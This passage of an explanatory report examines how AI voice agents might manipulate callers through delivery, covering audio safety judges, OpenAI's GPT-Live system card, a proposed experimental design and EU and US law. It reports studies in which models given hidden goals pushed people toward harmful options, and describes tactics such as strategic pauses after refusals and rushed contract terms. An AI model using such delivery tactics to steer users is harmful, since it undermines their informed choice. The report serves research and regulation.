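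The words can mislead these judges. Yang and colleagues compared the scores of OpenAI's gpt-audio with those of human experts and found a correlation of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model often inferred the tone from the words and overlooked how the speaker sounded. A judge with this weakness would be of little use in a matched-words test. Yang and colleagues also used separate programs to describe the voice and transcribe the words, then had a text model compare the two. This raised the correlation to 0.78 when the judge was given the user's true tone or other relevant trait, and to 0.72 when it had to infer this from the recording.

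Liu and colleagues report near-perfect agreement between their judge and people, but only on the ranking of five models, which is much easier to get right than a judgement of one reply. In the English test, Gemini 3 Pro judged comparisons that always included Gemini Audio, a related model, though the human ranking gives no sign that it favoured that model.

In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) tested whether audio models can recognise unsafe conversation. They made 24,000 versions of 100 harmless spoken dialogues, each version with one turn replaced by unsafe content such as harassment or deception. The models then rated how safe each dialogue was.

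Giving a judge the recording as well as the transcript did not always help. Qwen2-Audio put 80 per cent of pairs of severity levels in the right order with both, up from 67 per cent with the transcript alone, while MERaLiON fell from 94 to 92 per cent. For deception, the recording improved the ordering on average.

To isolate prosody, Ivry and Watanabe cut recordings into 160-millisecond pieces and played each piece backwards, which destroys the words but keeps the timing and the rise and fall in loudness. Prosody still affected some of the models acting as judges, mainly how well MERaLiON detected unsafe dialogues and how well Qwen2-Audio ranked them. Audio Flamingo 3's detection hardly changed. Ivry and Watanabe say the direction of the effect differs between judges and measures, but every clear effect in their figures for this experiment is negative. Either way, a tester who replaced one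 judge with another could get a different verdict on the same voice.

Because the unsafe turns in these dialogues also contained unsafe words, the experiment does not show whether an audio judge could recognise manipulation in a call like the internet provider's, where the transcript looks harmless.

### What OpenAI tested in GPT-Live

The system card that OpenAI published with GPT-Live in July 2026 describes two new sets of safety tests made for voice. One uses recordings of conversations that people had agreed to share. OpenAI transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and evaluated it for safety. The other uses difficult requests that OpenAI wrote from its safety policies and converted into speech.

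The card does not mention grading how a reply sounds, and it has no score for pitch, pauses, reply gaps or interruptions. Its categories, such as sexual content, self-harm and personal data, mainly concern what a model says. OpenAI also checks a model's output during a conversation, but the card does not say whether those checks cover tone. OpenAI may have done more than it published, but on the published evidence, a reply with acceptable words would pass however the model delivered it.

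Emotional reliance is probably the category where delivery matters most, since a disappointed "Oh, you're going?" can make it harder to end a conversation. The scores below compare GPT-Live with Advanced Voice Mode, and higher is better:

| Requests | Model | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| From real users | Full | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| From real users | Mini | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Written by OpenAI | Full | 0.72 | 0.91 |
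| Written by OpenAI | Mini | 0.72 | 0.89 |

The fall from 0.88 to 0.82 was not statistically significant, but the card doesn't give the number of conversations, so it is hard to know how large a real decline the test could have missed. OpenAI built the set around cases that Advanced Voice Mode had not handled ideally, which should, if anything, have favoured the new model and makes even a small fall more notable. Scores on the other set clearly improved. OpenAI warns that success on such clear-cut cases may not carry over to real conversations, which are often longer and more ambiguous and involve users who persist.

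OpenAI also had people inside and outside the company try to make the models misbehave, which is called red-teaming. They tested in several languages, with the system-level safeguards switched off, and completed two more rounds as OpenAI improved the models. They covered "scams and manipulation", but the card gives no separate result for it. It also doesn't specify whether they tested if the model would manipulate its user, help its user with a scam, or both. After the early rounds, OpenAI focused on several problems, including emotional reliance, and it reports that later rounds confirmed its fixes were robust.

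OpenAI formally tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as risks in the card, but not persuasion. Unlike OpenAI's card for GPT-4o, this one reports no measurement of how far the model could shift people's opinions.

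## How to measure whether delivery changes what people do

A voice model might speak differently when selling something, but the difference might not affect what people buy. A full test therefore has to measure both the model's behaviour and the listener's. It could have four steps: audit the model's delivery, test different combinations of delivery and wording, vary timing in live calls, and check whether any influence amounts to manipulation. Published research covers most of these steps, but no published study seems to combine them.

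The closest precedent, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in text conversations, in a study with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The model had a hidden goal in every conversation, such as promoting a risky investment, and in some it also had instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another group of participants read information cards instead.

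In conversations about public policy, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3 per cent of the model's replies when its instructions called for them and 8.8 per cent when they didn't. Yet people in the two groups often changed their beliefs and behaviour about equally. Counting the tactics alone would have suggested a much bigger difference, so a test of delivery should likewise measure the model's behaviour separately from its effects on people.

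### Step one: audit the model

The audit proposed here runs one voice model under two sets of instructions. One tells it to get callers to renew a contract, and the other tells it to explain the options without favouring any. Neither mentions the voice, but instructions can change delivery indirectly. Kaewtawee and colleagues found that instructions stressing politeness made their sales agent give up its turn too often.

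Everything else should stay the same. *Hear2Act* (2026), a test of whether assistants act on a speaker's tone, uses paired runs that share a scenario and differ in one condition. An audit could do this by playing the same recorded caller to both versions of the agent. Models vary from run to run, so testers would need to repeat each call many times. They should record the caller and the agent on separate channels, from which standard audio software can extract the following:

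| Feature | How to extract it |
|---|---|
| Pitch range | Cut the agent's speech into frames of about 25 milliseconds, find how fast the sound wave repeats in each voiced frame, and measure from the 10th to the 90th percentile |
| Loudness | Average the energy of the frames that contain speech, in decibels |
| Speed | Match the transcript to the sound and divide the number of syllables by the time spent speaking, without pauses |
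| Pauses | Count silences inside the agent's turns above a minimum length, such as 180 milliseconds |
| Reply gaps | Subtract the time the caller stops from the time the agent starts |
| Interruptions | Find places where the agent starts before the caller has finished and then keeps the turn |

Pitch range is best expressed in semitones, calculated as 12 × log₂(higher pitch ÷ lower pitch). Ranges of 180 to 240 hertz and 90 to 120 hertz are both about five semitones, so testers can compare high and low voices fairly. Interruptions are the hardest to extract because overlap alone doesn't show that the agent took the turn. A sound of a second or less is usually a backchannel, but any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, so testers should check that their result holds with several different cut-offs.

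The moment after a refusal probably matters most. Suppose the selling agent waits 0.9 seconds after "No, I'd rather cancel" and 0.3 seconds after "Yes, I'd like to renew", while the informing agent waits 0.5 and 0.4 seconds. A refusal slows the selling agent by 0.6 seconds and the informing agent by 0.1, so the sales goal accounts for 0.5 seconds of the selling agent's extra delay. Without the informing agent for comparison, a tester couldn't tell whether the whole delay came from refusals taking longer to process.

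The two agents will also choose different words, which affects how they speak. Testers could have both say some fixed sentences, such as "Your contract ends on 30 June". If the selling agent still says these more slowly or with a wider pitch range, the wording can't be the reason for the difference.

### Step two: cross the words with the delivery

The audit would supply a selling script, an informing script and a typical delivery for each. Researchers could then synthesise both scripts in both deliveries and randomly assign each listener one of the four versions.

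Research on speech often uses crossed designs like this. *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (2026) combined two levels each of pitch variation, loudness and duration to make eight versions of the same words. In *Neural Tracking of Continuous Speech Is Sensitive to Socially “Engaging” Prosodic Features* (2026), Domínguez-Arriola, Pérez and Pell crossed interesting and boring anecdotes with engaging and neutral delivery, and asked 31 listeners how long they would be willing to continue the conversation.

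A test of compliance should record a purchase instead. Yeomans, Boland and Collins (2023), in *A Practical Guide to Conversation Research*, warn that people predict and remember their own behaviour badly and may give answers that make them look good. Researchers could give each participant a few pounds to keep or to spend on the product. Suppose, purely hypothetically, that these shares of people bought it:

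| | Informing delivery | Selling delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Informing words | 30% | 35% |
| Selling words | 38% | 47% |

On their own, the selling words add 8 percentage points and the selling delivery adds 5. If the two effects were additive, using both would produce a rate of 43 per cent. The actual rate is 47 per cent, so the 17-point rise consists of 8 points from the words, 5 from the delivery and 4 from combining them.

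The size of the delivery effect depends on the script. Selling delivery adds 5 points to the informing words but 9 to the selling words, so a company that tested its voice only on a neutral script would underestimate the voice's effect in a sales call. Attributing the extra 4 points to the combination assumes that the effects of words and delivery add. If they multiplied, the expected rate with both would be 44.3 per cent, leaving less than 3 points to explain. Researchers should therefore publish all four rates.

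The combination could matter only because mismatched words and delivery sound odd, as a sales pitch in a flat voice may. The words and delivery match in the 30 and 47 per cent groups but not in the other two. Asking separate listeners how natural each version sounds would help to test this explanation. *Hear2Act* includes a similar check that an intended difference in tone is still present in the synthesised speech before any model takes the test.

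### Finding which part of a delivery matters

Even a clear result from step two would not show which feature caused the effect. Researchers could test features one at a time, but they might not think of the right ones. Reverse correlation avoids this problem by varying a voice at random and then working out which variations affected people's judgements.

In *Cracking the social code of speech prosody using reverse correlation* (2018), Ponsot, Burred and colleagues applied the method to recordings of the French word "bonjour". They flattened the pitch, then shifted it randomly at six points in the word. Listeners heard about 700 pairs of these versions in each of two sessions. One group of 21 people chose the more dominant voice in each pair, and another group of 23 chose the more trustworthy.

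For each point in the word, the researchers subtracted the average pitch of the rejected versions from that of the chosen ones. If the chosen versions averaged 20 cents above the baseline at the last point and the rejected ones 20 cents below, the difference there would be +40 cents, or four-tenths of a semitone. Together, the differences form the pitch pattern that listeners associate with the trait. That pattern was a gradual fall across both syllables for dominance and a rapid rise on the second syllable for trustworthiness.

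When Ponsot and colleagues applied the patterns to new recordings, the one for dominance also worked on other two-syllable words. The one for trustworthiness transferred poorly. Reversing it made new recordings of "bonjour" sound less trustworthy, but applying it unchanged did not make them sound significantly more trustworthy. A pattern learned from a greeting may therefore be a poor guide to how listeners will judge a sentence containing a price.

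Goupil and colleagues used the same method, with 20 French speakers each judging 880 pairs of invented words. Their listeners heard a falling pitch as honest, whereas Ponsot's heard a rising pitch as trustworthy. These opposite results for two seemingly similar traits are a good reason not to treat either rating as a substitute for measuring compliance.

A proposed extension would measure decisions instead of ratings. An agent could vary its pitch and pauses slightly at random on every call, and researchers could compare the calls that ended in a sale with those that didn't. This would take many calls, because each caller makes only one decision, while Ponsot's listeners made about 1,400. A large company has enough calls, and could use the same analysis to find the delivery that sells best.

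### Step three: randomise timing in live calls

Recordings of past calls can't show what effect timing has, because sellers respond to customers. *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (2025) found that salespeople decide when to give up largely based on a few obvious phrases, notably "no me interesa" ("I'm not interested"). If sellers also go quiet when they hear these phrases, silence will seem to hurt sales even if it has no effect.

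Editing the recordings would remove that problem, but it wouldn't show how callers react to the changed timing. A caller who hears nothing for 1.5 seconds may repeat her refusal, soften it or hang up, but a recording edited to add that silence still contains her original response.

Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction*, ran a controlled experiment inside a free conversation. Thirty-one single people went on four-minute video dates while software slightly increased or decreased the smiles their partners saw. They were most attracted to each other when the software increased both partners' smiles, and they didn't notice the changes. Because the researchers controlled the changes, the result can't simply mean that people smile more at someone they like.

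Similar tools exist for the voice. Arias Sarah writes in *Arias lab* that the team's DuckSoup platform can also change intonation during a live conversation. *DAVID*, another open-source tool, alters pitch and inflection in less than 20 milliseconds. Neither tool can make a person answer sooner, but a machine's reply speed is easier to control. Maslych and colleagues have published the software they used to delay a machine's spoken answers.

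The proposed trial would randomise how long the agent waits before replying to a refusal. When a caller first refuses an offer, the software would assign the call a delay of either 0.4 or 1.5 seconds, to be used after that refusal and any later one. The software should fix the wording of the first reply before applying the delay. Later replies may differ because the caller may respond differently, and those differences are part of the delay's effect.

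Assigning callers at the first refusal keeps the groups comparable, because the agent has treated everyone the same way until then. It also leaves out people who accept at once and never experience the delay. If half of all callers accepted at once, including them would reduce a 5-point effect to 2.5 points, and detecting it would take about four times as many people.

The analysis should compare callers by the gap the software assigned, even if some of them spoke again before it ended. The gap that occurs depends partly on the caller, so sorting calls by it would bring back the problem with ordinary recordings. With a full-duplex model, researchers would also have to override the model's timing, and they should check that it doesn't lose its place or talk over the caller afterwards.

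### How many people the test needs

The number of people needed in each group to compare two purchase rates, p₁ and p₂, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 allows a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 30 and 35 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,370 people in each group, compared with 36 people in total in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

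Detecting smaller effects requires far more people. The 4-point combination in the hypothetical example would take about 4,520 people in each of the four groups, or some 18,000 altogether, because its estimate contains the random error of all four rates. A rise from 30 to 31 per cent would take about 33,200 people in each of two groups. A company with a busy phone line could detect an effect that small, but few universities could afford a study of that size.

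*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) shows that even moderately large samples can give uncertain results. It recorded whether 2,012 people, divided among five conditions, kept a book they had selected. The rates ranged from 30.3 to 38.7 per cent, but even a gap of 7.4 points was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If the true rates in two groups were 30 and 35 per cent, a study with about 400 people in each group would detect the difference only about a third of the time.

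### Simulated listeners

Some simulated customers, which researchers might use in place of people to save money, react to pressure exactly as their designers decided they should. In *IB-RL* (2026), which trains sales agents, a simulated customer's three running scores fall by 0.12, 0.10 and 0.12 when the agent keeps asking for contact details after a clear refusal. These numbers may be sensible, but a test on this customer couldn't show whether persistence works on people.

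A simulator trained on human conversations should do better. The one in *Sell More, Play Less* (2026) learned from dialogues with paid online workers. In one example, the customer puts off a decision, then firmly refuses as the agent keeps pushing. The paper suggests that a general model, GPT-4o, may not become more resistant in this way. Both examples concern what the agent says, and a simulator that only reads text can't respond to a silence.

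*What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* compared people's responses with those of an audio model told to act as a participant, using the same clips for both. Before anyone relied on a simulated buyer, a similar comparison would need to show that its purchases match those of real people. Until then, simulated callers are best suited to trying out the audit. They may mislead even then, since Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in conversations with simulated people than with real ones.

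### Step four: separate manipulation from influence

A delivery that raises sales has influenced people, but it may have done so by making a good offer easier to follow. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful way to look for harm. The study gave 233 people hypothetical problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker within a budget. One tracker suited the stated needs. The others were a suspiciously cheap one that might not exist, one that was over budget, and one whose subscription would eventually cost more than the budget allowed. Participants rated every option, exchanged typed messages with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

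For some people the model was a neutral assistant, and for others it had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option. In the shopping problems, 61.4 per cent of decisions shifted in a harmful direction with the hidden goal and 28.3 per cent with the neutral assistant. The abstract gives 62.3 and 35.8 per cent, but the overall rate elsewhere in the paper fits the lower figures better. Shifts towards the best option fell from 31.7 per cent with the neutral assistant to 5.3 per cent with the hidden goal. Adding a list of psychological tactics to the hidden goal made no significant difference to either shift.

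"Harmful" shifts included moves from one bad option to another, so these figures overstate how many people gave up a good choice. A test of delivery should count moves from good to bad separately from moves between bad options. It should also keep the agent's words the same across deliveries, and have the agent promote the best option to half the participants and a bad one to the rest. A delivery that helps people understand should mainly increase choices of the best option. If it increases choices of the best and bad options equally, it is persuading people regardless of which option is better.

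Researchers could also check whether people stand by their choice once they know how the agent tried to influence them. They would explain the design of the delivery to a random half of each group and let everyone cancel at no cost. Some people will cancel because the explanation annoys them, so those who heard the neutral delivery need a similar explanation. If the explanation causes more cancellations after the selling delivery than after the neutral one, some of those purchases probably depended on people not knowing how the agent was trying to influence them.

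Asking people whether they were satisfied would not be enough, because 86.8 per cent of those who dealt with the manipulative agent in Sabour's shopping tasks found it helpful. Whether people keep a purchase is better evidence, but they may also keep it out of inertia or because they don't want to admit a mistake.

Finally, researchers could check whether delivery more strongly influences people who are less able to scrutinise an offer, such as those who are tired, hard of hearing or using a second language. Sabour and colleagues linked low self-esteem with harmful shifts in the shopping problems (p = 0.03), but they examined many traits, so this could be chance. They also excluded people with mental or physical illnesses, who may include some of the most vulnerable. Detecting a difference in effect between two groups requires samples as large as those for the combination in step two.

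| What researchers compare | Points towards better understanding | Points towards manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on good and bad options | Larger for good ones | Equal, or larger for bad ones |
| Cancellations after an explanation | No more than with neutral delivery | More than with neutral delivery |
| Effect on people less able to scrutinise the offer | No larger than on others | Larger than on others |

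These signs suggest manipulation but don't prove it. A person may regret a choice made for good reasons, and someone manoeuvred into a suitable contract may be happy to keep it. The audit can help in such cases by showing when the model slows down. If it does so only after refusals and only when it is selling something, the delay is unlikely to be for the caller's benefit.

### Other languages

A result from one language may not apply to another. The usual gap before a reply varies between languages, so researchers could set delays relative to it. They need similar care with pitch, particularly in languages such as Mandarin, where changing a syllable's pitch can change the word. Ponsot and colleagues tested only French speakers and left cultural differences for later research.

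People may also differ in how readily they act on what they hear. Akbulut and colleagues found differences between countries on every outcome they tested. Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the health and policy experiments, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action or spend money, although fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs. A company that tested only how a voice changes Americans' opinions could easily misjudge how it affects what people in India buy.

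### Research ethics

Telling participants which pause to listen for would probably change how they respond to it, so these experiments need some concealment. Arias-Sarah's participants consented to take part but learned about the altered smiles only afterwards. The researchers first asked increasingly specific questions to find out whether anyone had noticed, then explained the changes and told participants that the software might have caused any awkwardness on the dates. In a trial of sales calls, people could agree to receive a call from an AI and to learn some details later.

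Akbulut and colleagues argue that causing real harm in such experiments would be indefensible. They invented the charities, investment funds and food supplements, and required participants to pass a quiz on the debriefing. But people may behave differently when they could lose something important, and excluding vulnerable people leaves the risk to them unknown. A reasonable compromise would be to use small sums, refund every purchase and include vulnerable people only with extra support and an easy way to stop.

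Publishing the results could also help others manipulate people. Sabour and colleagues released their manipulative prompts, partly because the hidden goal caused most of the harm even without sophisticated tactics. That argument would be weaker for a pitch pattern or delay proven to work over thousands of calls. Researchers could publish the method and the size of the effect, and share the exact settings only with people who need to check them.

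## What existing law says about a persuasive machine voice

Suppose the woman who rang her internet provider hesitates after asking to cancel. The agent detects this, lowers its voice to describe the discount she would lose, and waits 1.5 seconds. It then goes through the terms of a new one-year contract at €40 a month, speaking much faster. Everything it says is true. Most rules written for AI voices would require only that she knows she is talking to a machine. A few broader rules might cover how it spoke to her.

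### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, did not delay it. To prove a violation, a regulator would have to show that the agent used a prohibited technique, that the technique appreciably impaired the caller's ability to make an informed decision, that she decided differently as a result, and that significant harm followed or was reasonably likely to.

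The prohibited techniques are subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The European Commission issued non-binding guidelines on the ban in February 2025. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* explains that subliminal techniques can include sounds too brief or subtle for people to notice. The woman can hear the low voice and the silence, so they probably aren't subliminal. Gradually shifting the agent's timbre towards hers would be closer to a subliminal technique.

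"Manipulative" is a better fit, because the Act's preamble includes techniques that people notice but cannot resist. The guidelines give the example of background audio that makes people anxious, and an uncomfortable silence could work similarly. The guidelines also mention altering a user's sense of time, which may make her impatient.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban can apply without any intention to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" seems to require it. The guidelines extend the ban to systems that learn manipulative techniques from training data or human feedback. A company could therefore not avoid it simply because nobody had programmed a manipulative pause.

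Impairment is harder to establish. The agent's fast speech comes closest to what the Act describes, because it makes arguments harder to judge. There is much weaker evidence that a lower voice or a silence leaves people less able to make an informed decision.

The biggest obstacle may be showing that the harm is significant. The contract costs €480 over the year, and the woman gets internet access in return. According to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*, the guidelines treat AI "dark patterns" as prohibited when they manipulate people into substantial financial commitments. A mortgage would be a much clearer case. The Act also covers harm to a group, so a regulator could point to thousands of unwanted renewals. The regulator would still have to argue that the harm was significant.

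The company could reply that human salespeople lower their voices too. The preamble exempts common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with other laws, and Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment. Article 5(1)(a) could in principle cover the agent's delivery, but the ban would probably not apply to this call.

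Cohen (2023) criticised an early draft of the Act for concentrating on subliminal stimuli, arguing that AI's growing ability to find and exploit individual weaknesses in perception and attention was the greater danger. The final Act also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, which Parliament added. A separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, so it does not cover indecision during a phone call.

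### Older European consumer law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 may be more useful against this agent, although it does not mention AI. It prohibits misleading and aggressive sales practices. A practice is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice and is likely to make her make a decision she would not otherwise have made. "Undue influence" means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision.

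The directive requires authorities assessing pressure to consider a practice's "timing, location, nature or persistence". The drafters were presumably thinking of late-night calls and salespeople who refuse to leave, but "timing" could also cover a silence within a call. Cutting off a caller each time she tries to cancel would fit these criteria better than a single 1.5-second pause.

The directive has two advantages over the AI Act for someone challenging a voice agent. It doesn't require significant harm, and its test is a practice's likely effect on an average consumer, so an authority need not prove why this particular woman renewed. The authority would still need some reason to think that the delivery affects decisions. For most features of timing, nobody has yet produced evidence of this with a speaking AI.

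### Software that hears hesitation

The AI Act has separate rules for emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring people's emotions *or intentions* from their biometric data. These rules could apply to the first thing the agent did, because software that concludes from the woman's voice that she is wavering is plausibly inferring an intention. Only measuring a silence does not count, and the Act's preamble similarly excludes merely detecting a whisper or a raised voice. An agent that guessed she was wavering from the words "I suppose" would also fall outside the definition, because a transcript is not biometric data.

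This distinction suits a cascaded system with a separate emotion detector. A full-duplex model may respond to hesitation without producing a label such as "uncertain", so its developer could argue that recognising emotion is not its purpose. That argument would be much harder to make for a company that told the model to listen for wavering customers.

Inferring a customer's emotions is legal in itself. The Act bans emotion inference in workplaces and schools, but Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that a call centre may track its customers' emotions by voice. It could not do this to its own staff, except for medical or safety reasons, so the law gives human sellers more protection from this kind of voice analysis than it gives buyers.

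Since 2 August 2026, companies using emotion recognition have had to tell people when they are exposed to it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) specify that this notice need not explain why the system is operating, though data-protection law may require such an explanation. The woman might learn that software was analysing her emotions, but not that the agent would slow down or speed up in response.

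Emotion recognition also counts as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The Omnibus postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. A company could therefore launch an emotion-reading sales agent before December 2027 and avoid the high-risk duties until it made a significant design change.

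### Telling European callers that they are talking to AI

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus did not postpone this duty, which began on 2 August 2026. The duty covers incoming and outgoing calls.

For telephone calls, the Commission's guidelines recommend opening with a spoken statement such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A distinctive tone alone is not enough. An agent that negotiates contracts should also disclose whom it is acting for, and any system must identify itself as AI if asked. One notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, including insurance, financial advice and complaints handling.

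The duty to disclose does not apply when it is obvious that the voice is a machine. The Commission would limit this exception to cases where an average person has almost no doubt. It lists vocal tone among the relevant factors, since the exception is harder to claim for a human-sounding voice than for a robotic one. More natural prosody therefore makes the duty more likely to apply, but the duty does not limit how persuasive that prosody may be.

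The notice must be "clear and distinguishable", so an agent could not comply by mumbling it quickly. But after giving proper notice, the agent could lower its voice, pause and speed up without breaching this duty. The Commission notes that a system that meets the transparency rules may still be illegal under other provisions.

Providers must also mark synthetic audio in a form that software can detect. Those with systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Callers won't hear this marking, and it contains no information about the agent's tactics.

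Article 50 also requires companies to label deep fakes, including cloned voices. In one of the Commission's examples, a broadcaster that uses AI to adjust volume or remove noise has not made a deep fake, provided it leaves the speakers' words and "their way of speaking" unchanged. This comes unusually close to regulating delivery, because the Commission recognises that changing how someone speaks can mislead people even when the words stay the same. However, Article 50 still only requires a label.

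### American robocall law

The main US federal rule on AI voices is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A company generally needs a person's consent before it uses one to call their mobile phone or to make a sales call to their home. The company must also state at the beginning of the message which business is responsible for the call.

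The Act covers calls that a company makes, so it would not apply to the woman in the example, who rang her provider. If the agent had rung her without consent, she could sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful. She would not need to prove that the voice had influenced her. But if she had consented, the Act would not restrict the agent's tone or timing.

The FCC's ruling is also less secure than it was in 2024. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that trial judges need not follow the agency's interpretation of the Act in private lawsuits. A company could therefore argue that a conversational AI's voice is neither "artificial" nor "prerecorded" as Congress meant those words. That argument seems weak for a synthetic voice, but a judge could now consider it afresh.

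In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose their use of AI both when asking for consent and at the start of each call. It had not adopted the proposal by the end of 2025. Even if adopted in that form, the rule would not regulate how the AI speaks.

### Unfair and deceptive selling

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, has broader power under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, including those on incoming and outgoing calls. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

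The FTC's endorsement guides, and many of its settlements with companies, already call for spoken disclosures in a "volume, speed, and cadence" that ordinary consumers can easily hear and understand. The agent's last move, rushing through the contract terms, is therefore the easiest to challenge. An investigator could compare how fast it spoke during the sales pitch and during the cancellation terms, and test how much listeners understood.

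The low voice and the pause would be harder cases. A confident tone is not an explicit claim, and a company would say that a pause is not a claim at all. The FTC might have a stronger case against a hesitation that suggested the agent was searching for a special discount when the software had already chosen the offer, because the delay would give the customer a false impression about the deal.

A practice can be unfair without creating a false impression, and the FTC accepts that a small harm to many people can be substantial. The small size of the €480 contract would therefore be less of an obstacle than it is under the EU's ban. But the company would argue that the woman could have avoided the harm by asking for more time or hanging up. The FTC would need evidence that the delivery prevented many callers from doing so.

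The legal status of truly subliminal sound is uncertain in the United States. *Will Smart Homes Be a New Target for Subliminal Messaging?*, an undated post by the law firm Wiley, reports that no federal law bans it in the media, apart from a rule on alcohol advertising. The FTC has said that subliminal advertisements would be deceptive, but that statement is not binding.

Another FTC regulation, the Telemarketing Sales Rule, limits silence at the start of a call. A telemarketer must generally connect the person it calls to a sales representative within two seconds of that person's greeting. The two-second limit exists because automatic diallers left people listening to silence. It shows that a regulator can write an enforceable limit in seconds, but it does not cover pauses later in the conversation.

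### Debt-collection calls

If the woman owed money and an outside collector used the same agent, stricter American rules would apply. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act prohibits conduct whose natural consequence is to harass, oppress or abuse someone. "Conduct" is broad enough to include a menacing tone or repeated interruptions. The Act also bans misleading statements and unfair methods. It mostly covers outside collectors, so a company collecting debts from its own customers is usually exempt.

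The more precise rules concern wording and frequency. As Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues note, a collector must disclose in its first communication that it is trying to collect a debt, and regulators presume harassment if it calls more than seven times in seven days. Regulators can quickly check the number of calls in a call log, but reasonable listeners may disagree about whether a collector's tone was abusive.

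The Thai law that Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues designed their agent to follow has a similar structure. It restricts calling hours, bans profanity and requires collectors to identify themselves and the creditor.

### State laws on bots and companions

Several American states require disclosure, but their definitions exclude many calls. California's bot law, in force since 2019, bans using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. The law applies only to "online" communication, which it defines in terms of websites and applications. It therefore appears not to cover an ordinary telephone call, though it would cover the same agent speaking through a company's app.

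Other laws include speech more clearly. Maine's 2025 law on AI chatbots in trade covers "aural" as well as written communication, and requires a notice if a reasonable consumer could think they were dealing with a person. Utah requires a business to disclose that it is using generative AI if a consumer clearly asks. Since January 2025, California has required the live announcement before certain automated recorded phone messages to disclose when the message uses an AI-generated voice, but an agent that answers customers' calls doesn't play such messages.

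New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. New York requires a spoken or written notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours during a long one. California requires a notice when a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, with extra reminders for children. Both laws apply to systems that sustain a relationship with the user, and both exempt ordinary customer service. They could cover a talking companion that sounds hurt when its user says goodbye, but they rely on notices and rules on self-harm and do not limit its tone.

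### Rules elsewhere

China has considered a more direct approach in draft measures that its internet regulator published in December 2025. They cover AI services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally, including through sound. The draft prohibited leading users into unreasonable decisions through algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps". It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and required companion services to let people leave when they asked.

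A voice AI could easily set an "emotional trap" through delivery alone, such as by going silent, as if hurt, after a user says she is leaving. The draft did not require significant harm, as the EU's ban does. But it left "unreasonable" undefined, and a brisk sales agent might not count as a service that engages people emotionally.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI. Britain relies partly on general consumer law, which bans aggressive selling in much the same terms as the EU directive.

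### What an investigator would have to prove

The rules that are easiest to enforce say the least about delivery:

| Rule | What it mainly concerns | Does it cover the woman's call? | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI notice, Article 50(1) | Identity | Yes | A recording of the start of the call |
| EU emotion-recognition notice | Analysis of the caller | Yes, if the software infers emotion or intention from her voice | The system's design and instructions |
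| EU manipulation ban, Article 5(1)(a) | Any technique, including delivery | Yes | Impaired judgement, a changed decision and significant harm |
| EU unfair-practices directive | Wording, pressure and timing | Yes | Likely effect on an average consumer |
| US robocall law | Consent and identity | No, because she made the call | Call and consent records |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Wording, design and delivery | Yes | A misleading impression, or substantial and unavoidable injury |
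| US debt-collection law | Wording, frequency and abusive conduct | No, because this is a sale | Call logs and recordings |
| California's bot law | Identity | Apparently not, on an ordinary telephone line | Intent to deceive |

EU penalties treat manipulation as more serious than a missing AI notice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a company that breaches the manipulation ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for a missing AI notice is €15 million or 3 per cent, but a regulator can prove that breach with one recording.

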